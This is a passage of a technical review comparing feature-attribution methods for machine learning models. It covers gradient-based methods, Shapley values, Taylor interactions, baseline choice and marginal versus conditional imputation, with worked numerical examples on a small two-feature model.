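*Functional Decomposition and Shapley Interactions for Interpreting Survival Models* (Langbein, Baniecki and colleagues, February 2026) extended the approach to models that predict when an event such as death will occur. Such a model outputs a curve over time, which may describe the hazard (the momentary risk of the event for people who have not yet had it) or the probability of surviving to each point in time. The paper's decomposition separates effects that change over time from those that stay constant, and its estimation method, SurvSHAP-IQ, computes Shapley interactions at each time point.

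In survival models, whether features interact can depend on which output is explained. The standard Cox model adds the features' effects on the log hazard, usually without interactions, so the effects multiply on the hazard itself. Suppose the hazard is 1 for a reference patient, 2 for a smoker, 3 for an older patient and 6 for an older smoker. The interaction is 6 − 2 − 3 + 1 = 2 on the hazard scale, but log 6 − log 2 − log 3 + log 1 = 0 on the log scale. Langbein and colleagues prove that the hazard and survival functions of a Cox model have interactions even if the features are independent.

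Pure, partial and full effects therefore agree for the log-hazard of a Cox model without interactions, but can disagree for its hazard. The same applies to a classifier that adds up effects on the log-odds and then converts the total to a probability. Two people using the same method, imputation and data can still get different attributions for such a model if one explains the log-odds and the other the probability.

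Time dependence can also spread between components. Suppose the log-hazard contains only the interaction t·x1·x2, where t is time, and x2 averages 1 across patients. Averaging over x2 leaves t·x1, so the main effect of x1 also changes over time, although the formula has no separate term for x1. Langbein and colleagues show that time dependence in an interaction can spread in this way to the effects of smaller sets of features. On the log-hazard scale, it cannot spread to larger sets if the features are independent, but on the hazard and survival scales it can spread to both smaller and larger sets.

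## What do gradient methods measure, and where do they fit in the decomposition?

Every method in the grid of pure, partial and full effects replaces features and compares the resulting outputs. Gradient methods instead use the partial derivative ∂F/∂xi, the rate at which the output responds to a very small change in feature i alone. They are attractive for image models because a single backward pass through a neural network gives the derivatives for all features at once, whereas occluding 50,000 pixels one at a time takes 50,000 runs.

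### A rate of change at one point

The plain gradient method uses the model's partial derivatives as attributions. In the model F(x1, x2) = 2·x1 + x1·x2², the derivative is 2 + x2² for x1 and 2·x1·x2 for x2, so the attributions at (1, 2) are 6 and 4.

Occlusion with the baseline (0, 0) also gave 6 and 4, but this is a coincidence. For x2, occlusion measures a drop of 4 over a distance of 2, or an average of 2 per unit. The derivative, also 4, is the rate at x2 = 2 alone, where the curve is steeper than its average over that distance. The two results also have different units, so recording x2 in tenths of its old unit would reduce the derivative from 4 to 0.4 but leave the occlusion result at 4.

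The derivative at one point can poorly predict the effect of a larger change. Suppose a credit score rises by 1 point for every 1,000 of income up to 50,000 and then levels off. For an applicant who earns 60,000, the derivative is 0, but replacing the income with 0 would lower the score by 50. The plain gradient therefore violates the sensitivity axiom, which says that if an input and a baseline differ in only one feature and have different predictions, that feature must get a nonzero attribution. This example contradicts Sarpong and Commey, who cite the plain gradient as a method that satisfies the axiom.

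A derivative can also be large when the model barely changes. The function x + 0.01·sin(1000·x) never differs from x by more than 0.01, but its derivative swings between −9 and 11. Two almost identical inputs can therefore get attributions with opposite signs. SmoothGrad reduces the problem by averaging the derivative over noisy copies of the input:

φi = E[∂F/∂xi(x + ε)],

where ε is random noise with standard deviation σ. For the wiggly function, noise with σ = 0.01 is enough to bring the average very close to 1. The noise can affect smooth models as well. In the small model, SmoothGrad gives x1 an attribution of 6 + σ², because x2² is larger on average over the noisy copies, while x2 keeps its 4.

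Neither the plain gradient nor SmoothGrad satisfies completeness, and neither has a place in the classification by Fumagalli and colleagues. Those researchers do point out one link between the gradient and functional ANOVA. Components that don't contain feature i have a derivative of zero with respect to it, so ∂F/∂xi is the sum of the derivatives of all the components that do. The same components make up the full effect of feature i, but the gradient adds their slopes instead of their values.

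### Gradient times Input

Gradient times Input converts the rate into an amount of output by multiplying it by the feature's distance from the baseline:

φi = (xi − bi)·∂F/∂xi(x).

This is how much the output would change between the baseline and the input if the rate at the input applied the whole way. In the small model, with the usual baseline of zero, the attributions of 6 and 8 sum to 14 instead of 6. The 8 for x2 is twice the actual drop when x2 falls to 0, because the curve flattens as x2 falls. For the applicant whose score has levelled off, the method underestimates the change, and income still gets 0.

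### Integrated Gradients

Integrated Gradients, which *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* introduced in 2017, uses the average rate between the baseline and the input instead of the rate at the input alone. It moves all the features from their baseline values to their actual values in a straight line and averages each derivative along the way:

φi = (xi − bi)·∫ ∂F/∂xi(b + α·(x − b)) dα, with α running from 0 to 1.

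At α = 0.25, for example, every feature has covered a quarter of the distance. In the small model, the path from (0, 0) to (1, 2) consists of the points (α, 2α):

- The derivative for x1 is 2 + 4α², which averages 2 + 4/3 = 10/3. Since x1 moves by 1, its attribution is 10/3.
- The derivative for x2 is 2·α·2α = 4α², which averages 4/3. Since x2 moves by 2, its attribution is 8/3.

These sum to 6, as completeness requires. At each point on the path, the output changes at a rate equal to the sum of (xi − bi)·∂F/∂xi over all features. Adding up that rate along the path gives F(x) − F(b), and adding up each feature's part separately gives its attribution. The method also gives a sensible result for the applicant whose score has levelled off. Income gets the full 50 points because the derivative is 1/1,000 over the first five sixths of the path and 0 over the rest.

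Software approximates the integral with a limited number of points. With two points, at α = 0.25 and α = 0.75, the small model's attributions are 3.25 and 2.5, which sum to only 5.75. With ten evenly spaced points, the sum is 5.99. A gap between the sum and F(x) − F(b) therefore means the approximation needs more points.

The Integrated Gradients formula is older than neural network explanations. In 1974, Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley extended the Shapley value to games with a continuum of players, each too small to matter alone. Economists used their result to divide costs. Sarpong and Commey explain that for a differentiable cost function, this result is exactly the Integrated Gradients formula.

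The ordinary Shapley value with baseline imputation also follows paths from the baseline to the input, but it moves one feature at a time. If x1 moves first, the path goes from (0, 0) to (1, 0) and then to (1, 2). The Shapley value averages the attributions from the two possible orders, while Integrated Gradients follows the straight line from baseline to input. Every path gives complete attributions, so we can't use completeness to choose among them.

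Further axioms narrow the choice. Implementation invariance requires two networks that compute the same function to get the same attributions. Another axiom is a version of Shapley's symmetry axiom. Together with sensitivity, completeness and linearity, these axioms single out the straight path within a certain class of methods. Sarpong and Commey report that Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2025) found three more sets of axioms with the same result, but note that every such theorem fixes the class of methods and the path in advance. The Shapley value with a fixed baseline also meets these axioms, but it is excluded from the comparison because it averages over several paths.

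These formulas partly explain why Krishna and colleagues found that Vanilla Gradient agreed with SmoothGrad, and Gradient times Input agreed with Integrated Gradients. In a logistic regression, each feature's derivative is its coefficient times a factor shared by all features, so Vanilla Gradient and SmoothGrad both rank features by their coefficients. Gradient times Input and Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero both rank them by coefficient times value. For this model, the agreement within each pair follows from algebra and is not evidence that either ranking is right.

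### Splitting components into Taylor terms

Integrated Gradients gives x1 its main effect of 2 plus a third of the interaction (4/3), and gives x2 the other two thirds. No row of the grid divides the interaction this way. To explain this split, we need smaller pieces than the functional ANOVA components.

Deng, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions*, take these pieces from the model's Taylor series. This series describes a smooth function near a baseline as a sum of terms, each containing powers of the features' distances from the baseline:

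I(κ) = [1/(κ1!·...·κd!)]·[a derivative of F at b]·(x1 − b1)^κ1·...·(xd − bd)^κd.

The exponents κ1, ..., κd are whole numbers, and the derivative is taken κ1 times with respect to x1, κ2 times with respect to x2, and so on. Each term belongs to the features whose exponents are not zero. Deng and colleagues call a term with several features a Taylor interaction and a term with one feature an independent effect.

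With the baseline (0, 0), the small model has two terms. The term 2·x1 has exponents (1, 0) and a value of 2. The term x1·x2² has exponents (1, 2) and a value of 4.

Fumagalli and colleagues prove that the Taylor terms belonging to a set of features add up to that set's component in the functional ANOVA with baseline imputation. When the features outside a set T are at baseline, every term that contains one of them has a factor of bi − bi = 0 and vanishes, so the value function F_T(x) is the sum of the terms that use only features in T. Subtracting the components of T's proper subsets leaves the terms that use every feature in T. Deng and colleagues had already proved that these sums equal the Harsanyi dividends, which amounts to the same result for interactions.

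A component can contain several terms. With the baseline (0, 1), the small model's interaction is x1·(x2² − 1), which equals 3 at (1, 2). If u = x2 − 1 is the distance of x2 from its baseline, this interaction is 2·x1·u + x1·u², and its two terms equal 2 and 1 at that point. Functional ANOVA gives only their sum, but gradient methods treat the two terms differently.

### How gradient methods weight each term

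Gradient times Input differentiates each term with respect to xi and multiplies the result by xi − bi. Differentiating (xi − bi)^κi gives κi·(xi − bi)^(κi − 1), and the multiplication brings the exponent back to κi. Each feature therefore gets every term it appears in, multiplied by its exponent in that term.

Integrated Gradients starts the same way, but it evaluates the derivative along the path, where every distance from the baseline is α times its final size. If the exponents in the term sum to K, the derivative has K − 1 of these distances as factors, so it is α^(K−1) times its value at the input. The average of α^(K−1) between 0 and 1 is 1/K. Each feature therefore gets a fraction κi/K of the term, its exponent divided by the sum of the exponents.

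Integrated Gradients splits the term x1·x2² in proportion to the exponents, so x1 gets a third and x2 gets two thirds. This is the same as writing the term as x1·x2·x2 and dividing it equally among the three factors. The Shapley value gives each feature half.

The following table compares the methods on the small model at (1, 2), with the baseline (0, 0) and therefore an interaction of 4.

| Method | Share of interaction to x1 | Share of interaction to x2 | Attribution of x1 | Attribution of x2 | Sum |
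|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure effect (ArchAttribute) | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Shapley value | 1/2 | 1/2 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1/3 | 2/3 | 3.33 | 2.67 | 6 |
| Full effect (occlusion) | 1 | 1 | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Gradient times Input | 1 | 2 | 6 | 8 | 14 |

Only Gradient times Input ranks x2 first, but a small change to the model makes Integrated Gradients do so too. If the main effect is x1 instead of 2·x1, the prediction is 5, and the Shapley values are 3 for x1 and 2 for x2. Integrated Gradients gives 2.33 and 2.67, even though both methods satisfy completeness and use the same baseline.

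If no feature in a term has an exponent above 1, Gradient times Input gives the same result as occlusion, and Integrated Gradients gives the same result as the Shapley value. Deng and colleagues propose that a faithful method should allocate each interaction completely and only to the features involved. The Shapley value and Integrated Gradients both do this, so this criterion can't be used to choose between them.

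In Deng and colleagues' formula for Integrated Gradients, each feature's share of an interaction depends on the exponents, not the pixel values. For x1·x2 at (1, 100), both features get 50. Deng and colleagues suggest that the Shapley value may suit image classification better because Integrated Gradients usually gives brighter pixels a larger part of an interaction, but their formula doesn't support this reason.

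Fumagalli and colleagues describe Gradient times Input as "more than full" because it multiplies each Taylor term by its exponent, which is at least 1. The description fits the small model, but the attribution can still be far too small if some terms are negative. For example, 1 − e^(−x) rises by 0.99 between x = 0 and x = 5, but Gradient times Input gives x only 0.03. The Taylor series is exact here, but its positive and negative terms almost cancel after the multiplication. This function has only one feature, so Gradient times Input can disagree with the other methods even without interactions.

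Deng and colleagues describe Gradient times Input differently, as a method that uses only first-order terms. They expand the model around the explained input, while Fumagalli and colleagues expand it around the baseline. Both descriptions are correct, but they refer to terms of different expansions. In the small model, the first-order terms around the baseline (0, 0) are 2 and 0, not 6 and 8.

### Interactions from second derivatives

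Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) use synergy functions to describe gradient methods, and Fumagalli and colleagues identify these functions with the components of baseline functional ANOVA. Each such component is zero whenever any of its features is at its baseline. In the small model, x1·x2² is the synergy of x1 and x2 because it is zero when either is 0. This property does not require a Taylor series, so synergy functions also exist for models with sharp corners.

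Integrated Hessians, which Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee introduced in 2021, uses gradients to measure interactions between pairs of inputs. It applies Integrated Gradients twice, first to the model and then to the resulting attributions. For the small model, the attribution of x1 as a function of the input is 2·x1 + (1/3)·x1·x2². Applying Integrated Gradients to this function assigns x2 two thirds of the second term. The interaction score is therefore 2/3·4/3 = 8/9, while the interaction itself is 4.

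Applying the method to x2 first and then to x1 gives another 8/9. The remaining 20/9 of the interaction goes to the scores for each feature paired with itself. The score for x2 paired with itself is 16/9, even though x2 has no effect when x1 is 0.

Fumagalli and colleagues conclude that Integrated Hessians includes the whole pairwise interaction plus a share of the larger ones. Their general formula gives each term a weight of κi·κj/K², where K is again the sum of the exponents. In the small model, that weight is 1·2/9 = 2/9, not 1, so their conclusion doesn't follow from the formula. Four runs of the model are enough to compute the interaction itself.

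### Rules that work layer by layer

Some methods divide a neural network's output among the neurons in the layer before it, then repeat this layer by layer until they reach the input features. They differ in the rule for dividing a neuron's share among the neurons that feed into it.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the prediction and, in its basic form, divides each neuron's score in proportion to its weighted inputs. If a neuron has a score of 6 and weighted inputs of 2 and 1, it passes on 4 and 2. The total should stay the same from layer to layer. DeepLIFT starts with the difference between the prediction and the baseline output. Its Rescale rule divides a neuron's score in proportion to each weighted input's change from its baseline value. DeepSHAP uses Shapley values to divide the scores.

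Grad-CAM, a popular method for image networks, uses the gradient at a hidden layer. A convolutional layer contains many channels, each of which responds to some pattern at every location in the image. Grad-CAM averages the gradient over each channel, multiplies the channel's activations by that average, adds up the results at each location, and sets negative totals to zero. Deng and colleagues find that Grad-CAM works much like Gradient times Input but explains regions of the hidden layer instead of pixels.

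Deng and colleagues describe DeepLIFT's Rescale rule with the same shares as Integrated Gradients, and DeepSHAP with the same shares as the Shapley value. These results apply within each layer. Once a method combines several layers, its attributions can depend on how the network performs the calculation, as two hypothetical networks for the small model show:

- The first network computes x2² in its hidden layer and then 2·x1 + x1·(x2²). DeepSHAP divides the interaction of 4 equally between x1 and x2², so x1 gets 4 and x2 gets 2.
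- The second network computes u = x1·x2 in its hidden layer and then 2·x1 + u·x2. DeepSHAP gives u and x2 half of the interaction each, and then divides the 2 for u equally between x1 and x2. Both features get 3.

The two networks are the same function, so every method that depends only on the function would give them the same explanation. A functional ANOVA of the whole model cannot describe the difference between the networks because it uses only the model's inputs and outputs. TreeSHAP had a similar problem, where rearranging a tree changed the attributions.

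LRP-αβ, a variant that handles positive and negative inputs separately, departs further from the framework. Deng and colleagues show that it can assign a feature part of an interaction that doesn't involve that feature, which pure, partial and full effects never do.

### How well the Taylor account fits

Functional ANOVA does not contain enough information to predict gradient attributions. At (1, 2), with the baseline (0, 0), the small model F and H(x1, x2) = 2·x1 + 2·x1·x2 both have a prediction of 6, a main effect of 2 for x1 and an interaction of 4. Their pure effects, Shapley values and occlusion results are identical. But Integrated Gradients attributes 3.33 to x1 and 2.67 to x2 for F, and 4 and 2 for H, because x2 is squared in F but not in H. Fumagalli and colleagues acknowledge that some gradient methods work at a finer level than the components in their decomposition.

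The exponent can depend on an arbitrary choice of coding. Suppose x2 is the side of a square plot of land and an engineer stores the area, w = x2², instead. The model becomes 2·x1 + x1·w and makes the same predictions. The Shapley values are still 4 and 2, but the Integrated Gradients attributions change from 3.33 and 2.67 to 4 and 2. A user who sees Integrated Gradients as another kind of partial effect might not expect this, because storing the area neither adds nor removes information.

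More seriously, the theorem assumes the model equals its Taylor series. Many neural networks are built from ReLU units, which return their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Such a network consists of flat pieces joined at sharp corners. Its Taylor series describes only the piece that contains the baseline, and doesn't exist if the baseline lies on a corner.

The exponent rule can fail when a model contains even one ReLU. The model x1 − ReLU(x1 − x2) returns the smaller of its two inputs. At (1, 2), the prediction is 1, but setting either feature to 0 makes the output 0, so the entire prediction is an interaction. The Shapley value gives each feature 1/2, and occlusion gives each 1. Gradient times Input and Integrated Gradients both give 1 to x1 and 0 to x2, because x1 is the smaller input along the whole path and small changes in x2 have no effect. The exponent rule would never divide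 a single Taylor interaction this way, because every feature in the interaction has an exponent of at least 1 and therefore receives a share.

This result generalises to ReLU networks without bias terms (constants added inside their units). Doubling every feature in such a network doubles the output, so the gradient is the same all along the straight path from zero. Gradient times Input and Integrated Gradients therefore give identical, complete attributions, and "more than full" is the wrong description of Gradient times Input on these networks. Sarpong and Commey add that a common version of LRP also matches Gradient times Input on them.

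Deng and colleagues recognise that the Taylor expansion does not apply to ReLU networks. They propose learning about such networks from similar ones that use softplus, a smooth approximation of ReLU. But softplus, though smooth, matches its Taylor series around 0 only up to a distance of about 3.14. Sharpening the curve brings it closer to ReLU but shrinks the region where the Taylor account holds. For a curve ten times sharper, the distance is only about 0.314.

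Deng and colleagues also tested their formulas for seven methods on models trained to recognise handwritten digits. For a small network with smooth sigmoid units, the formulas' predictions differed from the actual attributions by 0.82 percent for Integrated Gradients, 1.18 percent for the Shapley value and 2.46 percent for occlusion. For quadratic models, the errors were zero or nearly zero.

The test was easier than it appears from these numbers. The researchers used only terms whose exponents sum to 1 or 2, and they created each baseline by adding random noise to the explained input. Almost any smooth function looks quadratic over a short enough distance, so small errors near the input are little evidence of accuracy for a distant baseline such as a black image. The limit on exponents also meant that every interaction was a product of two features with exponents of 1. Integrated Gradients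 and the Shapley value both divide such a product equally, so the experiment did not test the unequal shares that distinguish them. The proofs establish those shares for models that equal their Taylor series, but the experiment provides no evidence that the shares hold approximately for realistic networks.

### How the baseline affects gradient attributions

Integrated Gradients always needs a baseline, and changing it can reverse the explanation. For the small model at (1, 2), three baselines give these results:

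| Baseline | Attribution of x1 | Attribution of x2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 3.33 | 2.67 | 6 |
| (0, 1) | 4.33 | 1.67 | 6 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 4 | 4 |

In the last row, x1 gets 0 because its baseline value equals its actual value. The factor xi − bi has the same effect in images. With a black baseline, every black pixel gets an attribution of 0, even if the network recognises an animal by its black ears. A white baseline would let the ears get credit but would give 0 to white pixels.

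The second row shows that moving the baseline from (0, 0) to (0, 1) changes both the size of the interaction and how it is divided. x1 now gets 4/9 of the interaction instead of 1/3, because the interaction now contains a term with equal exponents. The Shapley value would divide the interaction equally with either baseline.

Fumagalli and colleagues state that the baseline strongly affects Integrated Gradients, citing Sturmfels and colleagues (2020) and Koenen and Wright (2024). This sensitivity becomes a problem when someone shows an attribution map without naming the baseline, but it is not an error in itself.

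Expected Gradients averages Integrated Gradients attributions over many baselines, usually drawn from the data, rather than relying on one. Suppose half the data are at (0, 0) and half at (1, 2). The first baseline gives attributions of 3.33 and 2.67, and the second gives 0 and 0 because it is the input being explained. The averages are 1.67 and 1.33. They sum to 3, the difference between the prediction of 6 and the average prediction of 3.

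Averaging baseline components over the data gives the components for marginal imputation, so Fumagalli and colleagues classify Expected Gradients as a partial effect with marginal imputation. But Expected Gradients still divides each interaction in proportion to the features' exponents, so it can differ from the marginal Shapley values, which are 2 and 1 for the same data. Sarpong and Commey describe GradientSHAP as an estimator of the expected Shapley value, but it samples the same average as Expected Gradients, so with enough samples it would approach 1.67 and 1.33 here.

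Another gradient method, accumulated local effects (ALE), describes how a model responds over a feature's whole range. It averages the derivative over records whose feature value is close to a given point, then adds up these averages from the bottom of the range upwards. Fumagalli and colleagues place ALE with conditional imputation because it averages over similar records. They find it hard to say exactly which components it captures.

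The path is also a choice. The straight path from a black image to a photograph passes through darkened versions of the photograph, which may look unlike anything in the training data. Sarpong and Commey mention alternatives that adapt the path to the model, go through blurred versions of the image, or use a generative model to keep the intermediate images realistic.

Gradient methods also depend on how the model behaves for unrealistic inputs, even when every point on the path is realistic, though only for inputs extremely close to the path. The section on perturbation methods compared F with G(x1, x2) = x2 + x1·x2² for data in which x2 is always twice x1. The two models agree on all realistic inputs, and the straight path from (0, 0) to (1, 2) contains only such inputs. But Integrated Gradients gives x1 and x2 attributions of 3.33 and 2.67 for F, and 1.33 and 4.67 for G. They differ because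 a derivative with respect to x1 measures how the output changes when x1 moves and x2 does not, which never happens in these data.

### Does the map depend on what the network learned?

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) showed that whether a gradient map highlights the right object in an image is an unreliable test of the map, though people often use it. Adebayo and colleagues compared maps before and after replacing a trained network's weights with random values, which destroys what the network has learned. A method that explains the network's decision should then produce a different map. The plain gradient's maps changed, but those from Guided Backpropagation, a variant that discards negative signals on the way back through the network, hardly did.

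Deng and colleagues cite Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), who proved that Guided Backpropagation essentially reconstructs part of the input image. For a picture of a dog, the map therefore shows the dog's edges whether or not the network used them. Guided Backpropagation is not among the fourteen methods that Deng and colleagues express with Taylor terms.

Multiplying by the input can create a milder form of the same illusion. If an image shows a bright object on a black background, Gradient times Input assigns 0 to the background whatever the gradient is, so the object's outline remains visible even when the weights are random. Comparing the attribution values inside the outline is more informative than looking at its shape.

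Passing the randomisation check is only a minimum requirement. A method can respond to the network's weights and still measure something other than what the user wants to know. The plain gradient passes, but it would show no effect of income for the applicant with the levelled-off score, because a small raise would not change the score, even though losing the income altogether would.

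## What changes when features are correlated?

When features are correlated, knowing one gives information about the others. Only conditional imputation uses this information to fill in missing features, so the three imputations can decompose the same model quite differently.

### Three decompositions of the small model

Suppose the two features in F(x1, x2) = 2·x1 + x1·x2² follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and have a correlation of 0.5. We again explain the prediction of 6 at (1, 2), with the average input (0, 0) as the baseline. All three decompositions start from 0, because the baseline output and the average output are both 0.

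If we know only x1, marginal imputation gives a value of 2·1 + 1·1 = 3, because x2² averages 1. If we know only x2, it gives 0, because x1 averages 0 and both terms of the model contain x1.

Conditional imputation also gives 3 when we know only x1. Among inputs with x1 = 1, x2 has a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.75, so x2² averages 0.25 + 0.75 = 1. But when we know only that x2 = 2, x1 averages 0.5·2 = 1, so the output averages 2·1 + 1·4 = 6, which is already the full prediction.

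| Imputation | Main effect of x1 | Main effect of x2 | Interaction | Shapley value of x1 | Shapley value of x2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline (0, 0) | 2 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Marginal | 3 | 0 | 3 | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| Conditional | 3 | 6 | −3 | 1.5 | 4.5 |

The conditional Shapley values are the marginal ones in reverse. A high value of x2 makes a high x1 more likely, and here the value of x1 we would expect from x2 is 1, which is its actual value. Once we know x2, learning x1 doesn't change the expected output, so the full effect of x1 is 0. With marginal imputation, the full effect of x1 is 6, because the model returns 0 on average without x1.

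The marginal Shapley values of this model are 4.5 for x1 and 1.5 for x2 at any correlation. For a correlation of ρ, the conditional Shapley values are 4.5 − 6·ρ for x1 and 1.5 + 6·ρ for x2. These match the marginal values at ρ = 0 and equal each other at ρ = 0.25. At ρ = 0.9, they are −0.9 and 6.9. Given x2 = 2 at that correlation, the expected value of x1 is 1.8 and the expected output is 10.8, so learning that x1 is only 1 lowers the expected output.

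Fumagalli and colleagues prove that for a linear model, baseline imputation at the mean matches marginal imputation however strongly the features are correlated. The other cases of agreement described earlier require independent features. If the features are independent, marginal and conditional imputation agree for any model, and all three imputation methods agree if the model is also linear in each feature separately.

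Conditional imputation can disagree with the others even when the model is linear. For example, the model x1 + x2 predicts 2 at (1, 1). With the same correlation of 0.5, the expected value of x2 when x1 = 1 is 0.5, so x1 has a conditional main effect of 1.5, and so does x2. These sum to 3, so the decomposition includes an interaction of −1. The model only adds its features, and the interaction corrects for information that the main effects counted twice. Therefore, neither a conditional interaction between correlated features nor a gap between their pure and full effects is evidence that the model combines them non-additively.

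### An experiment with four features

Fumagalli and colleagues also varied the correlation between features in their simulated data, setting it to 0, 0.5 or 0.9 for every pair. The model was the earlier formula 2·x1 + 2·x2 + 2·x3 + x1·x2 + x1·x2·x3, and the data included a fourth feature, x4, that the formula does not use. They fitted a linear regression with the correct interaction terms to 10,000 samples and explained the prediction at (1, 1, 1, 1). They repeated this 30 times, using the true conditional distributions rather than estimates from data.

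The fitted models reproduced the formula almost perfectly. At a correlation of 0.9, the formula gives these attributions:

| Imputation and effect | x1 | x2 | x3 | x4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal, pure | 2 | 2 | 2.9 | 0 |
| Marginal, partial | 2.38 | 2.38 | 2.33 | 0 |
| Marginal, full | 4 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Conditional, pure | 6.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 6.37 |
| Conditional, partial | 1.81 | 1.81 | 1.79 | 1.68 |
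| Conditional, full | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0 |

The conditional pure effects are almost equally high for all four features, including x4, which the model ignores. Each feature nearly determines the other three, so any one of them predicts the output fairly well. The full effects are close to zero for the same reason, since removing a feature loses little information when three near-copies remain. x4's partial effect is almost a quarter of the total of 7.1.

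Correlation can affect marginal attributions too. The pure effect of x3 rises from 2 to 2.9, although the formula has not changed. This happens because marginal imputation draws x1 and x2 from the same record when only x3 is known, so their product averages 0.9 instead of 0. Baseline attributions at the mean do not change with the correlation.

### The causal argument for marginal imputation

Janzing and colleagues argue that marginal imputation is the right choice even when a good estimate of the conditional averages is available. They treat a program's inputs as causes of its output. To measure the effect of one input, we should set it to a value and leave the others as they were. In the notation of causal inference, this is

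E[F(X) | do(X_S = x_S)] = E[F(x_S, X_-S)],

where "do" means that someone sets the value instead of merely observing it. The right-hand side is marginal imputation. Observing a value also tells us about the other inputs, so a conditional average mixes the input's own effect with theirs. The 6 that x2 gets as its conditional main effect in the small model arises this way, because the output averages 6 only if x1 tends to be high whenever x2 is.

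Their simplest example, like the earlier model that returns y² and ignores x, shows that conditional Shapley values can credit an input the program never uses, while marginal Shapley values do not. Marginal values are clearly the right choice for finding out which inputs the program used.

Janzing and colleagues' experiments add less support than this example. They generated linear models, took each feature's coefficient times its distance from the mean as its true attribution, and found that marginal Shapley values came much closer to it. They found the same with linear models trained on smartphone sensor data. But marginal Shapley values for a linear model are exactly this product, so defining the true attribution this way already assumes that they are correct.

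The causal argument also depends on what someone intervenes on. Janzing and colleagues consider changes to a model's inputs, which don't affect each other. Changing the real feature behind an input can also change other features. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) defines attributions for interventions on these real features. The attributions match marginal Shapley values if two features are correlated because of a common cause, and conditional Shapley values if the features influence each other in a cycle.

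In the small model, the direction of causation alone can determine which feature ranks higher. If x1 causes x2, setting x2 leaves x1 at its average of 0, and the causal attributions are 4.5 for x1 and 1.5 for x2. If x2 causes x1, setting x2 to 2 raises x1 to 1 on average, and the attributions are 1.5 for x1 and 4.5 for x2. Causal reasoning therefore supports marginal imputation for questions about the program, but not for every causal question about the features.

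### The case for staying on the data

Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) defend conditional imputation in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*. Marginal imputation often produces inputs outside the data manifold, the region where real data lie. They call this a garbage-in-garbage-out problem.

They tested the objection on simulated data with a known explanation. Each of the 10,000 records had 20 features. In a normal record, all 20 were noisy readings of the same hidden value, either 0 or 1. In the 1 percent of records that were outliers, the first five features were readings of the opposite value. An isolation forest, a tree-based method for finding unusual records, identified every outlier. A correct explanation of an outlier should therefore give the five largest attributions to the first five features.

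Marginal Shapley values failed this test for a quarter of the outliers when noise was lowest and for two thirds when it was highest. Conditional Shapley values failed far less often. Combining normal records whose hidden value was 0 with normal records whose hidden value was 1 created new outliers, so the marginal calculation compared the features against a distorted group.

This is good evidence that marginal attributions can miss what makes a record unusual. It does not show that they misrepresent the forest, which does flag the mixed records as outliers. The test also favours conditional imputation, because Frye and colleagues knew the distribution that generated the data, whereas in practice analysts have to estimate it.

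Frye and colleagues also describe how a developer could hide discrimination from marginal attributions. If other features reveal a person's sex, the developer can replace sex in the model with a calculation from those features. The predictions stay the same, but the marginal attribution of sex drops to zero.

In one demonstration, researchers trained a neural network to predict whether a person's income exceeds $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for depending on sex. The new network made the same prediction as the original for 98.5 percent of the data. Its marginal Shapley value for sex averaged zero over the data, but its conditional Shapley values were similar to those of the original network.

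The zero attribution is correct if an auditor wants to know whether the network still responds to the sex column, but it would mislead one who wants to know whether predictions still differ between men and women. A large conditional attribution is not proof of discrimination either, since sex gets one whenever it is correlated with something the model uses. Comparing the predictions for men and women would answer the second question more directly.

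Frye and colleagues also show that if a model's predicted probabilities match the true ones, conditional attributions value a set of features at the probability of the outcome given those features. They checked this with survey data on drug use, where a random forest predicted whether someone had taken LSD from ten yes-or-no answers. They trained a separate forest on each of the 1,024 subsets of the ten answers and calculated how much each answer improved accuracy on average. The results agreed with the conditional Shapley values of the original forest.

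This makes conditional attributions useful for learning which features carry information about an outcome. But in this limit, the attributions don't depend on how the model computes its predictions, so two perfect models that use entirely different features would get the same explanation.

Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, warn that assuming that features are independent "may give very wrong explanations", even for a linear model. They treat conditional Shapley values as the truth and measure error against them. For the same kind of model, Janzing and colleagues treat marginal Shapley values as the truth. Each group's preferred method is more accurate by its own standard, so these comparisons don't show which standard to use.

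Aas and colleagues also propose summing the attributions of dependent features and reporting only the total. In the small model, x1 and x2 together get 6 under either imputation, and only the split between them differs. Reporting the total avoids that difference and is enough when readers don't need to know which feature in the group matters.

### Explaining the model or explaining the data

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues that marginal imputation suits Shapley values meant to be true to the model, and conditional imputation suits those meant to be true to the data.

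A linear model trained on health records of 25,535 people predicted death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index (BMI). Conditional Shapley values still gave BMI some of the credit, as they did with the unused features in the earlier diabetes model. Including BMI in the explanation also lowered the attributions of the other features. Conditional attributions thus depend on which features the explanation includes, even if the model doesn't use them.

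For the model-focused case, Chen and colleagues trained a logistic regression to predict loan defaults. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value and replaced up to ten of them, one at a time, with their averages. The predicted log-odds of default fell much faster with the marginal ranking.

This follows arithmetically because the log-odds in a logistic regression are a linear function of the features, and the marginal Shapley value of a feature is exactly the amount by which the log-odds change when the feature moves to its average. The test therefore confirms that marginal values describe edits to the model's inputs. It doesn't show that applicants could use these values to improve their chances, because a person who changes one circumstance often changes others with it.

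The data-focused case used the activity of 1,000 genes in patients with leukaemia. Chen and colleagues simulated each patient's response to a drug as the sum of 40 randomly chosen genes plus noise. They trained a lasso regression, which tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the others. Ranking genes by conditional Shapley value recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by marginal Shapley value, because conditional imputation assigned importance to genes the lasso had dropped.

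In the same experiment, Chen and colleagues also replaced the lasso with an elastic net, a regression that spreads its coefficients across correlated genes. Marginal Shapley values of the elastic net recovered the genes about as well as conditional values of the lasso. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while computing the conditional values took six hours. A researcher who wants to learn about the data may therefore do better to change the model than to switch to conditional values. However, the simulated response was linear, so the comparison may not hold for more complex biology.

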